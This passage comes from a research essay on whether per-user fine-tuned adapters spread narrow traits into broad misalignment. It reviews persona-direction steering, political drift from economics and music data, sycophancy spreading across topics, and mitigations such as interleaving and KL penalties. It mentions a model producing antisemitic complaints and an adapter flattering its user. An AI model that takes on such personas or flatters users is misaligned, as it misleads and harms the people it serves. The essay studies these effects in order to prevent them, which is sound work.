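This is a guess based on six single runs, and some other results don't fit it. A rank-32 adapter trained on the same data ended with a loss no higher than 0.144, yet 6.6% of its coherent prose was misaligned. Full fine-tuning produced almost no misalignment in the main run, although it ended at a loss of about 0.2, where we would expect plenty based on the table. The studies also used different Qwen models and conversation formats. In one comparison, Drake and Eberstadt got misalignment rates of 2.1% with the model's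 own chat format and 4.8% with plain text.

A company can't determine a safe rank from either study because it doesn't know where on the curve a given customer's data will put the adapter. Two customers' adapters with the same rank and learning rate could fall at different points on the curve because one customer has a longer history.

### Why a thin adapter might change the whole character

Cundy proposes much the same mechanism as Drake and Eberstadt. Pretraining data includes a lot of text by and about unpleasant people, so a pretrained model can already write like them. An adapter can make the model produce quietly sabotaged code either by building a new, specific skill or by making the model a little more like someone who would sabotage code. A new skill takes several coordinated changes, and a low-rank adapter has little room for them. Strengthening a character that the model can already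 play might take only one direction, which is all a rank-one adapter has. Cundy calls this "method-acting".

Martin's adapter could learn the specific skill of recognizing the group he despises and sneering at it, while otherwise behaving as before. A simpler change would be to make the assistant more contemptuous in general. That would predict the sneers in his history nearly as well, but it would be worse at predicting his thousands of polite conversations about spreadsheets. The insecure-code data contain no similar conversations to counteract a general change during training.

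The mechanism requires something inside the model that corresponds to the character. To look for it, researchers record the model's activations while it gives misaligned answers and while it gives aligned ones, then subtract the aligned average from the misaligned average. The result is a persona direction, and strengthening it makes the model act like a misaligned character.

Drake and Eberstadt used cosine similarity to measure how far training had moved the model along this direction. A value of 1 means movement straight towards the persona, 0 means unrelated movement, and a negative value means movement away from it. The similarity was 0.17 at rank one, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. That fits the proposed mechanism well, but they measured it on the same answers that they had used to define the direction. On an independent set of texts, every value was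 negative, from −0.03 at rank one to −0.08 at rank 64 and −0.21 with full fine-tuning. Thin adapters still stayed closer to the persona than full fine-tuning did, but the second measurement doesn't show them moving towards it.

They also tested whether the persona is a shortcut. Nudging the untrained model towards the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random nudge had no effect. But the slope for secure code was −0.37, so about 70% of the benefit has nothing to do with the security holes and may reflect something harmless that the misaligned answers and the code have in common. After full fine-tuning, the slope was close to zero, as expected if the model had learned a separate skill and no longer needed the shortcut.

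Evidence from other models makes the general idea more plausible. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal representations before and after fine-tuning and found several features associated with misaligned characters. One of them, a "toxic persona", most strongly controlled emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened some connected with safety and with being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its responses to be misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

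The inclusion of sarcasm on that list is concerning because Martin's favourite responses contain a lot of it. None of these studies tested whether training on sarcasm alone would also produce the other items on the list.

### Moving the direction into another model

A direction could differ between misaligned and aligned answers without causing the difference, so Drake and Eberstadt tested for a causal effect by moving the direction from one model to another.

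They took the persona direction from models that insecure-code adapters had made misaligned. They then added it to the activations in five of the later layers of a model that had not been trained on the insecure code, while that model answered the eight questions. In one version, the direction came from a fine-tuned assistant, and the recipient was Qwen2.5-32B with no fine-tuning. The two models shared only their pretraining, so the recipient's misalignment couldn't have come from being fine-tuned in the same way.

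Over three seeds, the transplant made 2.83% of responses misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same strength. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions. In a larger run with a different seed, the rates were 3.55% for the persona direction, 0.90% for a random one and 0.55% with nothing added. The researchers left out another seed because its model had given only one misaligned answer in 251, too few to compute a direction from.

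The effect is small but probably real. It also held on 20 questions not used to find the direction, at 6.3% against 3.4% for a random direction. Removing a direction had a larger effect. In a model misaligned by bad medical advice, removing that model's own persona direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The remaining misalignment must depend on something else, or on more than one direction.

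When the researchers added the direction from the insecure-code models to the ordinary Qwen assistant, without any fine-tuning, none of its 800 responses to the eight questions was misaligned. This assistant is the closest match to a company's shared model, so the result matters more for Martin than the positive results do. But a second persona direction, which they built from the assistant's own responses to instructions to be evil or ethical, made 11.5% of its responses misaligned. One added direction can evidently make the assistant misaligned, even though the one from the insecure-code models did not.

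Nadaf reached a similar conclusion with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant. He had the model read the same responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious, so any difference in the activations came from how the model represented the speaker. The differences in four domains, including code and medicine, overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would. When he added them to the unmodified assistant's activations, misalignment rose with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4%, while random additions of the same strength had no such effect.

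In all of these experiments, the researchers add a direction by hand and choose its strength. The results show that one direction can be enough to change a model's behavior on many topics, but not that training on a particular user's data will find that direction. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model towards the persona throughout full fine-tuning on insecure code, then removed the push. They found that 0.5% of responses were misaligned, the same rate as after fine-tuning without the push.

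### Whether there is one such direction

If every narrow dataset strengthened the same persona direction, a company could monitor that direction in each customer's adapter. Several results count against this.

Earlier work had reported that a rank-one adapter abruptly changes direction at about the time misalignment appears, so Rao and colleagues looked for this warning sign during training. They saw one sharp turn, near step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur when they misaligned the model again. The adapter's direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model was becoming better or worse.

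*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared the directions that different datasets produce. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment, so a company that used the wrong direction as its safeguard could make misalignment worse.

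The format of the data explains part of this. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as code without changing its content, and the cosine with the original direction fell to 0.46 in a Qwen model. Converting datasets from advice to code, or from code to advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found some common machinery in three separately trained adapters on a small Qwen model. Three of the five attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that contributed most to misalignment were in the same places in all three adapters.

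Drake and Eberstadt's measurements also suggest that the overlap is partial. After they corrected for features that all activations share, the code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the cosines for five other pairs of datasets were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from the same dataset with different seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Each dataset seems to strengthen its own unpleasant character, and the characters have only a little in common.

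Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation in favor of a simpler one, that training changes a model's response to a prompt more the closer the prompt is to the training data. They took 822 prompts from real users that a model could answer in an evil way, and measured each one's distance from the training data in the base model's activations. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, the closest prompts got the most evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference, which is their main reason for thinking that fine-tuning does something other than make the model play a character.

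The two explanations may be compatible. In a rank-one adapter, the size of the push along B depends on A·x, and prompts that resemble the training data will tend to give a larger A·x. An adapter could therefore strengthen one persona direction everywhere, but more strongly on prompts like those it was trained on. An instruction to be evil has no A, so there is no reason to expect its effect to weaken on prompts unlike the training data.

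This finding is the most encouraging so far for narrowness, because it means the spread has some limits. But requests can be close in a model's activations without being close in topic. For the three advice datasets, open-ended requests such as "write me a poem" were closer to the training data than requests with one right answer, whatever their subject. Martin's spreadsheet formulas might therefore be fairly safe from the spread, but an open question about how to treat a new neighbour might not be. His adapter would also learn from ordinary chats, which have the same format as everything else he asks.

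### What this does to the third premise

The third premise, that a smaller adapter has a smaller effect, is not true in general. An adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, has made a model misaligned on topics far from the adapter's training data. It would also be wrong to conclude that smaller adapters have larger effects, because the effects of training on bad medical advice spread almost as widely with full fine-tuning as with an adapter.

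A weaker version of the premise holds: an adapter that has learned almost nothing changes almost nothing. The rank-one adapter trained at the lowest learning rate did not change the model's conduct, but it didn't write any code either. An equally harmless adapter for Martin would probably not have learned to agree with him about the group he despises.

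## Whether ordinary opinions and tastes spread after fine-tuning

A typical user's history contains opinions about tax, favourite songs and complaints about work. Few people would give their own assistant insecure code or dangerous medical advice. If harmful data were the only kind that changed a model's behaviour on other topics, a company could screen each history for harm and safely train an adapter on the rest.

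An experiment on GPT-4.1 makes that plan look doubtful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The right-leaning answers stress incentives and the costs of regulation, and the left-leaning ones stress inequality and market failure. All of them are in dry academic prose, and the instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics. The researchers also wrote 100 short questions about music, with one set of answers that prefers country and another that prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set of answers, all of which passed OpenAI's moderation check.

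A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning) in ten areas far from the training data, including criminal justice, health and history before 1900. Training on right-leaning economics moved the average score 0.20 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved it 0.20 to the left, with a clear shift in all ten areas. Training on the country-music answers moved it about 0.22 to the right, and training on the other music answers moved it about 0.15 to the left. The models' answers about shopping and daily life also shifted, usually by less. Their answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

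The paired design makes this convincing. Fine-tuning can change a model's values even when the data have no obvious slant. *VISA* (2026) reports such drift after training on maths, medicine and law, so a shift in one model would prove little. But the left and right versions of each dataset answer the same questions in a similar style, and they moved the model in opposite directions, so the stance must explain much of the difference. The balanced economics answers moved the model 0.05 to the right, probably because GPT-4.1 starts out left of centre.

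Data that a business might use had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on about fifty answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant who treats individual complaints as signs of systemic problems moved the model 90% as far to the left as the left-leaning economics answers did.

The tone of training data can matter as well as the opinions in it. In another test, the researchers rewrote accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. A model fine-tuned on this advice became much more credulous about alternative medicine, and even about gardening and the weather. An adapter that learns how a user writes could also pick up assumptions that usually go with that style.

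### Extreme answers to leading questions

Graham and colleagues also asked each model 85 provocative questions about hard-right views and 85 about hard-left views. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
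| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The jump from 0.09 to 0.65 for country music is startling. When asked about Jewish people, that model produced complaints about their supposed power, although its training data contained no politics.

Part of the rise is unrelated to ideology, though. All five fine-tuned models became more extreme on both sets of questions, and training on right-leaning economics raised the hard-left score almost as much as training on left-leaning economics did. Weakened safety training would explain this, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes the same weakening after training on grade-school maths. The gap between the two music models, 0.37 on the hard-right questions, is the fairest measure of how much musical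 taste contributed.

The economics results are less certain because they changed when the researchers reran the hard-right questions with five answers to each. Right-leaning and balanced economics first tied at 0.28, which suggested that the right-wing slant added nothing, but they scored 0.40 and 0.29 in the rerun. The country-music score barely changed, at 0.64.

Training a model to express a pleasant value can also make it less safe. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained rank-4 adapters on existing preference data, each to express one of fifteen values. Training for creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests more than training for violence or deception did. However, the creativity set had about 31,000 comparisons and the violence set had 637, and the researchers also told each model in its prompt to express the value. In models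 that already had assistant training, that instruction produced most of the effect.

Leading questions exaggerate how often a user would see extreme answers, because ordinary requests rarely bring up topics like the great replacement theory. But the country-music model's answers also shifted to the right on questionnaires that people wrote for other purposes. On 1,506 questions from Pew surveys, GPT-4.1's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', while the country-music model's were closer to Republicans'. On a German voting-advice quiz, the original model agreed most with the Greens. The country-music model agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. Its agreement with the AfD was 89%, compared with 24% for the original model.

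### From a prompt to an adapter

The researchers also tested how much of the shift comes from associations GPT-4.1 already had. They put five training examples in the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. They conclude that prompting reveals the direction of the spread and that fine-tuning pushes it further.

That holds for left-leaning economics, where five examples moved the ten unrelated areas by an average of 0.15 and fine-tuning moved them by 0.20. It doesn't hold well for right-leaning economics, where the examples produced most of fine-tuning's effect on economics questions but moved the other areas by only about 0.01 on average, and moved the model to the left on criminal justice. A company that previewed a customer's adapter by putting a few old conversations in a prompt could therefore see nothing wrong and still get a large shift after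 training. The study doesn't compare examples with fine-tuning for the country-music model.

GPT-4.1 is a closed model, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service changes the weights. The replication on Google's Gemma-3 is closer to a per-user adapter, because it used rank-64 LoRA on a frozen model with 12 billion weights. Gemma moved 0.04 to the right after training on right-leaning economics and 0.09 to the left after training on left-leaning economics. These shifts were in the expected directions but much smaller than GPT-4.1's. Training on balanced answers moved Gemma 0.06 to the right, further than training on right-leaning ones, so the rightward shift alone isn't evidence of spread, though the gap between the left-trained and right-trained models still is.

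Halving the rank to 32 reduced both shifts, to 0.02 and 0.06. This is one run at each rank, and the insecure-code experiments on a large Qwen model found the opposite pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, suggest a reason not to rely on either. Across five models that they trained on unsafe advice or flattery, the rate of the behaviour on the training topic predicted its rate on other topics. The relationship is close to a straight line once each rate p is converted with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve:

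Φ⁻¹(p on another topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p on the training topic)

The conversion turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 16% into −1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe advice in 84% of its medical answers would also give it in 31% of its answers about home repairs. Training it only until the medical rate reached 50% would lower the home-repair rate to 16%. In the Qwen model they studied most closely, changing the rank moved β by at most 0.13. On this evidence, a smaller adapter mostly moves a model along the same line, so the trained behavior spreads less only when the model has also learned less of it.

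### Favourite sports teams

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports a less clear result. Terry trained two rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one on 99 teams from the American South and the other on 98 teams from coastal states. Every training example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with a team name as the answer. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

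Terry preregistered nine questions that had the models rate subjects such as gay marriage, abortion, immigration and the two main American parties from 0 to 9. The original model's ratings barely varied on most questions, while both adapted models' ratings were spread much more widely. For example, the original model gave gay marriage a 9, but both adapted models sometimes gave it a 1. They also often gave the US immigration enforcement agency a 0, where the original gave it a 5.

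But the prediction was wrong, because the two models changed in much the same way. Both became more favourable to gun rights, a conservative position, and to abortion, a liberal one. When Terry asked them to explain their most unusual ratings, some replies defended the rating, some contradicted it, and one was about taco ingredients.

Terry offers several explanations. The training data consist entirely of firm preferences, so the adapters may have taught the model to express opinions when it would otherwise decline to give any. They may also have made the model less coherent, which would make the ratings partly noise. Something about sports could also have contributed. The first two explanations would affect both models equally, which fits the results better than an explanation based on regional politics.

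The country-music answers describe a believable person, but the favourite-team data don't, because a bare team name gives no reasons and nobody has 98 favourite teams. One of the music answers recommends songs for children with "real instruments, and lyrics that aren't filthy", which is a moral judgement as well as a taste, and others disparage hip-hop. A playlist of country songs would probably reveal much less about politics, and its effects might spread less too.

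### The kind of person who holds a view

The usual explanation for the economics and music results is the inference account of emergent misalignment. The model infers what kind of person would give the answers it was fine-tuned on, then expresses that person's other views. Here the inferred person is ordinary, since someone who prefers low taxes on capital is probably conservative rather than malicious.

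A simplified calculation shows why the inference can become so extreme. Suppose a model weighs two kinds of speaker, a conservative and a progressive, and treats each training answer as separate evidence:

odds after training = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Lᵢ is how many times more likely the conservative is to give answer i. If praise for country music is only 1.2 times as likely from a conservative, five such answers multiply the odds by about 2.5, and a hundred multiply them by about 83 million. But all hundred answers reflect the single fact that the speaker likes country, which should count roughly once. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but if it does something similar, it would turn a weak stereotype into near certainty, and a hundred training examples would have far more effect than five in a prompt.

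Unlike emergent misalignment, this spread does not seem to make the model malicious. Graham and colleagues gave their models 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, which a malicious model would have encouraged. The right-leaning economics model had become more extreme about politics, but it pushed back slightly more than the original GPT-4.1 did (0.82 against 0.74).

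The boundary with emergent misalignment isn't sharp, because some of the people the models infer are hateful. The country-music model's answers about Jewish people would count as misaligned by almost any standard. The study doesn't report how its opinion models do on the eight standard questions. However, the model in the critique *Position* gave some misaligned answers after training on aesthetic preferences, so training on tastes can evidently also lead to emergent misalignment.

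Other evidence suggests that an inferred person isn't the whole explanation. Models trained on right-leaning economics more often chose "starboard" over "port" and "clockwise" over "counterclockwise". Conservatives aren't known for these preferences, so this is probably a loose association between words. Graham and colleagues base the inferred-person account on reading the models' answers and leave the cause open. They didn't check for anything like the persona directions found in misaligned models.

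In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models to lean left or right on one political topic at a time, such as race or immigration, and compared the activity of individual neurons. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly between the left and right versions on all six topics, and only about 0.65% did so for particular topics. Copying the first group's activity from a right-leaning model into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying the second group's activity mainly affected the matching topic. However, freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by only about 20%, so most of it must happen some other way.

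### A country fan who votes left

Ruth, another imaginary user, loves country music and votes left. She has talked to her assistant about songs for a year, but rarely about politics. If her adapter generalizes the same way as the country-music model, then when she asks for a letter about prison reform, the draft will argue for longer sentences. She may catch that, but she is less likely to notice if a summary of the local candidates favours the one she would vote against.

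The assistant presents someone else's political views as Ruth's. A test for harmful answers would miss this, because the answers aren't malicious and a conservative reader might find them perfectly reasonable. If Ruth voted for the right, the same adapter would suit her, but only by luck, since the company couldn't tell from her music conversations how she votes.

Many people are like Ruth. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a voter can look moderate because their strongly liberal and strongly conservative opinions cancel out. The language models in that study were about as consistent as strong partisans. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were 9.7% harder to steer towards a person whose opinion is unusual for their group, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. Those models were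 given a description of the person in a prompt and were not trained on the person, but the result suggests that a model's existing associations make it harder to steer towards someone like Ruth.

The person the model infers may be worse than Martin, who despises only one group. In the model's training data, many of the people who sneer at that group probably sneer at several others too, and some may deny atrocities or admire dictators. Martin might be appalled by all of that. If his adapter makes his assistant imitate the typical writer of such text, the assistant will express prejudices he never had, and may present them to him daily as his own.

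A tendency to agree with the user could spread even more easily than prejudice, and Martin rewards it in his ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on flattering answers about law or medicine, and the models then flattered users almost as often about finance, security or sport. An adapter that learns to agree with Martin about the group might therefore also agree with him about his tax return. However, all of the topics in the study involve giving advice, and every training example was flattering.

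### What a real history would add

Synthetic data may have made the spread look stronger than it would be for a real person. Claude wrote the answers to fit a stance, so each dataset is a purer example of its type than any human is. Graham and colleagues had six other AI models label the music answers and the options in a multiple-choice test as left or right without seeing the intended labels, and they agreed in 92% of forced choices. This shows only that the models share the stereotype, not that country fans are conservative.

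The researchers also trained on questions and answers published by American think tanks. The right-leaning set of 147, mostly about tax, moved the model 0.07 to the right, and the left-leaning set of 92 moved it 0.11 to the left. The share of highly extreme answers to the provocative questions rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning set and to 5.1% after training on the left-leaning one. So spread doesn't depend on synthetic text, though these sets are openly political and the organizations wrote them to support a position.

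A real history would also contain evidence against the stereotype. Suppose, in the simplified calculation, that a progressive is 50 times more likely than a conservative to mention voting left. If the model treats five such remarks as separate evidence, they would outweigh all hundred of Ruth's answers about country music. The model can't correct its guess this way from a history with no politics in it.

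Mixing in everyday requests can still dilute the effect. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of answers to coding and household questions, left-leaning economics kept about half of its effect and still shifted the model in all ten areas, while right-leaning economics kept a clear effect in only two. Martin's contempt makes up much less than half of his history, which is encouraging. But the researchers didn't test this kind of mixing on the country-music model, which had the most extreme results.

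It is less certain that a model will use the personal evidence it has. Some researchers build "digital twins", models meant to answer new questions as a particular person would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models could predict a person's answers to a personality questionnaire from that person's writing. In many cases the predictions stayed close to what the model would predict for people in general. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists reliance on demographic information among the main distortions in digital twins. An adapter trained on thousands of Ruth's conversations might do better, but more data of the wrong kind would only strengthen the stereotype.

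### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have trained adapters on the histories of real people with objectionable values and then tested those adapters for broad misalignment. That experiment would be the most direct way to answer the question about Martin.

Several studies come close to testing this. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaire items that measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and found antisocial behaviour beyond the items themselves. But a questionnaire isolates the unpleasant trait, whereas Martin's history mixes it with recipes. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) studies the conflict between staying faithful to a harmful persona and staying safe, but it uses descriptions of people instead of their records. Work on digital twins starts from real individuals, but according to *Synthetic Personalities*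 (2026), the researchers who fine-tune models for this use the pooled answers of many people. OPPU and its successors train on one real person at a time, but they test only tasks such as tagging films.

The direct test would need volunteers willing to share a long conversation history and answer questions about their views, including objectionable ones. For each volunteer, researchers would train one adapter on the whole history and another on the history without the objectionable conversations, using several seeds for each. They would ask both adapters the eight standard questions, along with questions about other groups and about ordinary subjects such as recipes. They would then compare the answers with the volunteer's own, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether an assistant had become worse than its user or reflected the user accurately.

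Researchers could first run a check that requires no fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues pushed the original GPT-4o towards its "toxic persona" and measured how well it predicted each training set. It predicted bad advice better than before, and nearly all the good advice worse. They suggest that this measure could identify datasets likely to cause misalignment. Researchers could use it on Martin's history to see whether his sneers outweigh the spreadsheets and recipes enough for a generally toxic character to predict his conversations better than an ordinary assistant does.

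## Training methods meant to keep a value to its own topic

If such a check shows that a toxic character predicts Martin's conversations unusually well, the company could refuse to train an adapter for him or change the training so that the contempt stays limited to the one group. Kaczér and colleagues compared several such changes. They checked whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour in its training data, whether that behaviour spread to unrelated topics, whether harmless tasks were as easy to learn as before, and whether the answers stayed coherent.

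Requiring that a model still learn bad behaviour makes sense because an adapter that learns nothing passes every test of spread, and because the purpose of personalization is to teach the narrow behaviour.

### The methods

Kaczér and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for two Qwen assistants, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. They used four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They used the eight standard questions, each in three formats, to measure how far the harmful behavior spread beyond the training topic, and 30 unseen questions on that topic to measure learning within it.

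The most obvious method is to penalize the model for departing from the original. With the penalty, training minimizes

ordinary loss + λ × KL(adapted model, original model)

The researchers set the penalty's strength, λ, to 0.1 and measured the divergence on the training examples, so the penalty discourages change on the same examples where the model is supposed to change. A related method, LDIFS, penalizes the squared distance between the two models' internal activations instead of the difference between their predictions.

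Preventive steering uses a persona direction, computed from the model's activations when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be helpful. The researchers added five times this direction to the activations during training, but not afterwards. If the addition already makes the model evil enough to predict the harmful answers, training should move the weights less in that direction.

Inoculation prompting does much the same thing with words. The model is trained with the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and its normal instructions are restored after training. The idea is that the model can learn to give harmful answers as a way of following instructions, without making them part of its character. The security-course version of the insecure-code data probably worked for a similar reason, since the user had asked for the vulnerable code.

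The remaining method, interleaving, leaves the training procedure alone and mixes ordinary, harmless exchanges into the data. Kaczér and colleagues added 5%, or about 270 examples to a set of 5,400. They either picked these at random from a public collection or ranked the collection by a score:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

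The small constant ε keeps the score from becoming very large when the aligned model's loss is close to zero. If the aligned model has a loss of 0.8 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.2, the score is about 0.5. A spreadsheet formula that all the models predict equally well scores zero. The highest scores go to answers that a misaligned character would be unlikely to give. Many of these were refusals, and the researchers filtered them out because they made the trained models less coherent on general questions. They also never scored examples with a misaligned model that had been trained on the dataset being tested, because a company wouldn't have such a model for a new customer's data.

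### What stopped the spread, and what stopped the learning

Averaging the results over the four datasets gives these rates of misaligned answers:

| Method | Smaller model, general questions | Smaller model, training topic | Larger model, general questions | Larger model, training topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | – | – |
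| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

A good method has a low rate on general questions and a rate on the training topic close to the one in the first row. LDIFS had almost no effect. The KL penalty and preventive steering nearly eliminated the spread, but partly by keeping the model from learning what was in the data. With preventive steering, the larger model gave bad medical advice in 3% of its medical answers, down from 64%. An adapter that Martin's company trained this way might not sneer at anyone, even the group he despises. Insecure code was the exception, since the larger model still wrote it 46% of the time, down from 57%, with almost no spread.

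Selected interleaving did best overall. It kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour in both models and removed about 95% of the spread in the smaller one and 85% in the larger one. In the larger model, selecting the interleaved examples was hardly better than picking them at random when they made up 5% of the data, but substantially better at 50%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point mean little.

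Another variant interleaved the original model's own answers to ordinary prompts. In the larger model, this left 5.1% misalignment on general questions and 42.9% on the training topic. Only about 2% of the general answers were incoherent, compared with about 8% for selected interleaving. Martin's history already contains thousands of his assistant's own answers about spreadsheets and recipes. If the company trains on them along with the sneers, it gets a good deal of interleaving without preparing extra data.

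That optimism needs qualifying, because Graham and colleagues mixed left-leaning economics answers with an equal number of everyday ones and still saw about half the political shift. This is probably because an evil character would give bad everyday answers, while a progressive gives the same laundry advice as anyone else, so everyday answers are evidence against an evil character but not against a progressive one. To protect Ruth's politics, the company would need examples that a conservative character would be unlikely to produce. It could find them with the same score by replacing the misaligned models with models trained on conservative opinions, but nobody seems to have tried this.

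### What happened to harmless learning

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the methods interfere with harmless fine-tuning by using algebra problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%, depending on the swap. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at zero or 1%. The original model gave the correct answers very low probability, so the penalty strongly discouraged learning them. The other methods did not have this problem.

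The KL penalty did better on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. There it slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning, at 45% against 42%. The researchers leave open how often the penalty would hurt real customers. A user's wish for answers that sneer at one group may be closer to the swapped algebra task, because a well-trained assistant would almost never write such an answer on its own.

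Preventive steering had a different weakness, which appeared in a small test of reinforcement learning on school maths. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but adding the evil direction at full strength during training reduced it to 38%. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and a model that is being pushed towards evil makes poor attempts. With inoculation prompting or interleaving, accuracy still reached 91% or slightly more. The drop under preventive steering matters for any company that trains a policy on the scores of a personalized reward model.

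In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) object to comparisons of this kind because a method that blocks all generalization looks good when the narrow behaviour and its spread are two forms of the same trait. Customers usually want some of what a model learns to generalize. Martin's preference for short answers, for example, should apply to his recipes too. Riché and colleagues therefore built nine set-ups in which the training data showed two traits, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports, and tested whether a method could let the first spread while suppressing the second. The KL penalty did worst overall, even though they measured it on neutral text and picked the best of three strengths for each set-up.

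They didn't test interleaving, which might do less well by this standard. Ordinary exchanges from a public collection would teach Martin's adapter the usual tone and length along with the usual decency. His own past conversations would be better material if they already have the short answers he likes.

### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

On one account, a value is hard to keep to its own topic because training tends to produce changes that spread to other topics. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026, as Kaczér and colleagues summarize them, that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become misaligned on only one topic, and that the general solution is also more stable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause of the spread as contested, but a toy rank-one adapter illustrates the claim about size.

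As before, the number A·x sets how strongly the adapter acts. Suppose the lists of numbers for all prompts share a part of length 10, and the lists for prompts about the group Martin despises also have a part of length 1 in a separate direction. Training on the sneers requires A·x to be 1 for those prompts.

The narrow solution is an A that uses only the extra part. It must have length 1, and it gives 0 for every prompt that isn't about the group. An A that uses only the shared part needs a length of only 0.1, and it gives 1 for every prompt. The shortest possible A points in the same direction as the list for prompts about the group. Its length is slightly under 0.1, and it gives 0.99 for all other prompts. Training only on prompts about the group will find this shortest A, because each step moves A along the lists it has seen. The contempt would then be 99% as strong when Martin asks about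 soup as when he asks about the group.

If the training data also includes ordinary conversations, A·x should be 0 for them. Relying on the shared part would then produce errors, so only the narrow solution fits the data. Interleaving presumably works this way, by making the broad solution wrong rather than merely discouraging it. A real adapter has many layers and the parts overlap in messier ways, so a few hundred examples can fail to remove all of the value's spread to other topics.

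Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions without changing the data. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen assistant on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to move the model from one solution to another. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other but was clearly better aligned on general questions. The largest alignment gap in such a pair shrank steadily as they asked more questions, as it would if it were mostly noise.

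This shows that training is unlikely to find a narrow solution by chance. But the interleaving results are good evidence that narrow solutions exist, because those models gave as much bad advice on the training topic with a small fraction of the spread to other topics.

The claim about stability is more troubling for a company that updates its adapters. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's team could hold a model to the narrow behaviour with a KL penalty, but a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment general. A company that trained Martin's adapter with the penalty in January and updated it without the penalty in February could lose the containment it had achieved.

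### Inoculation and its price

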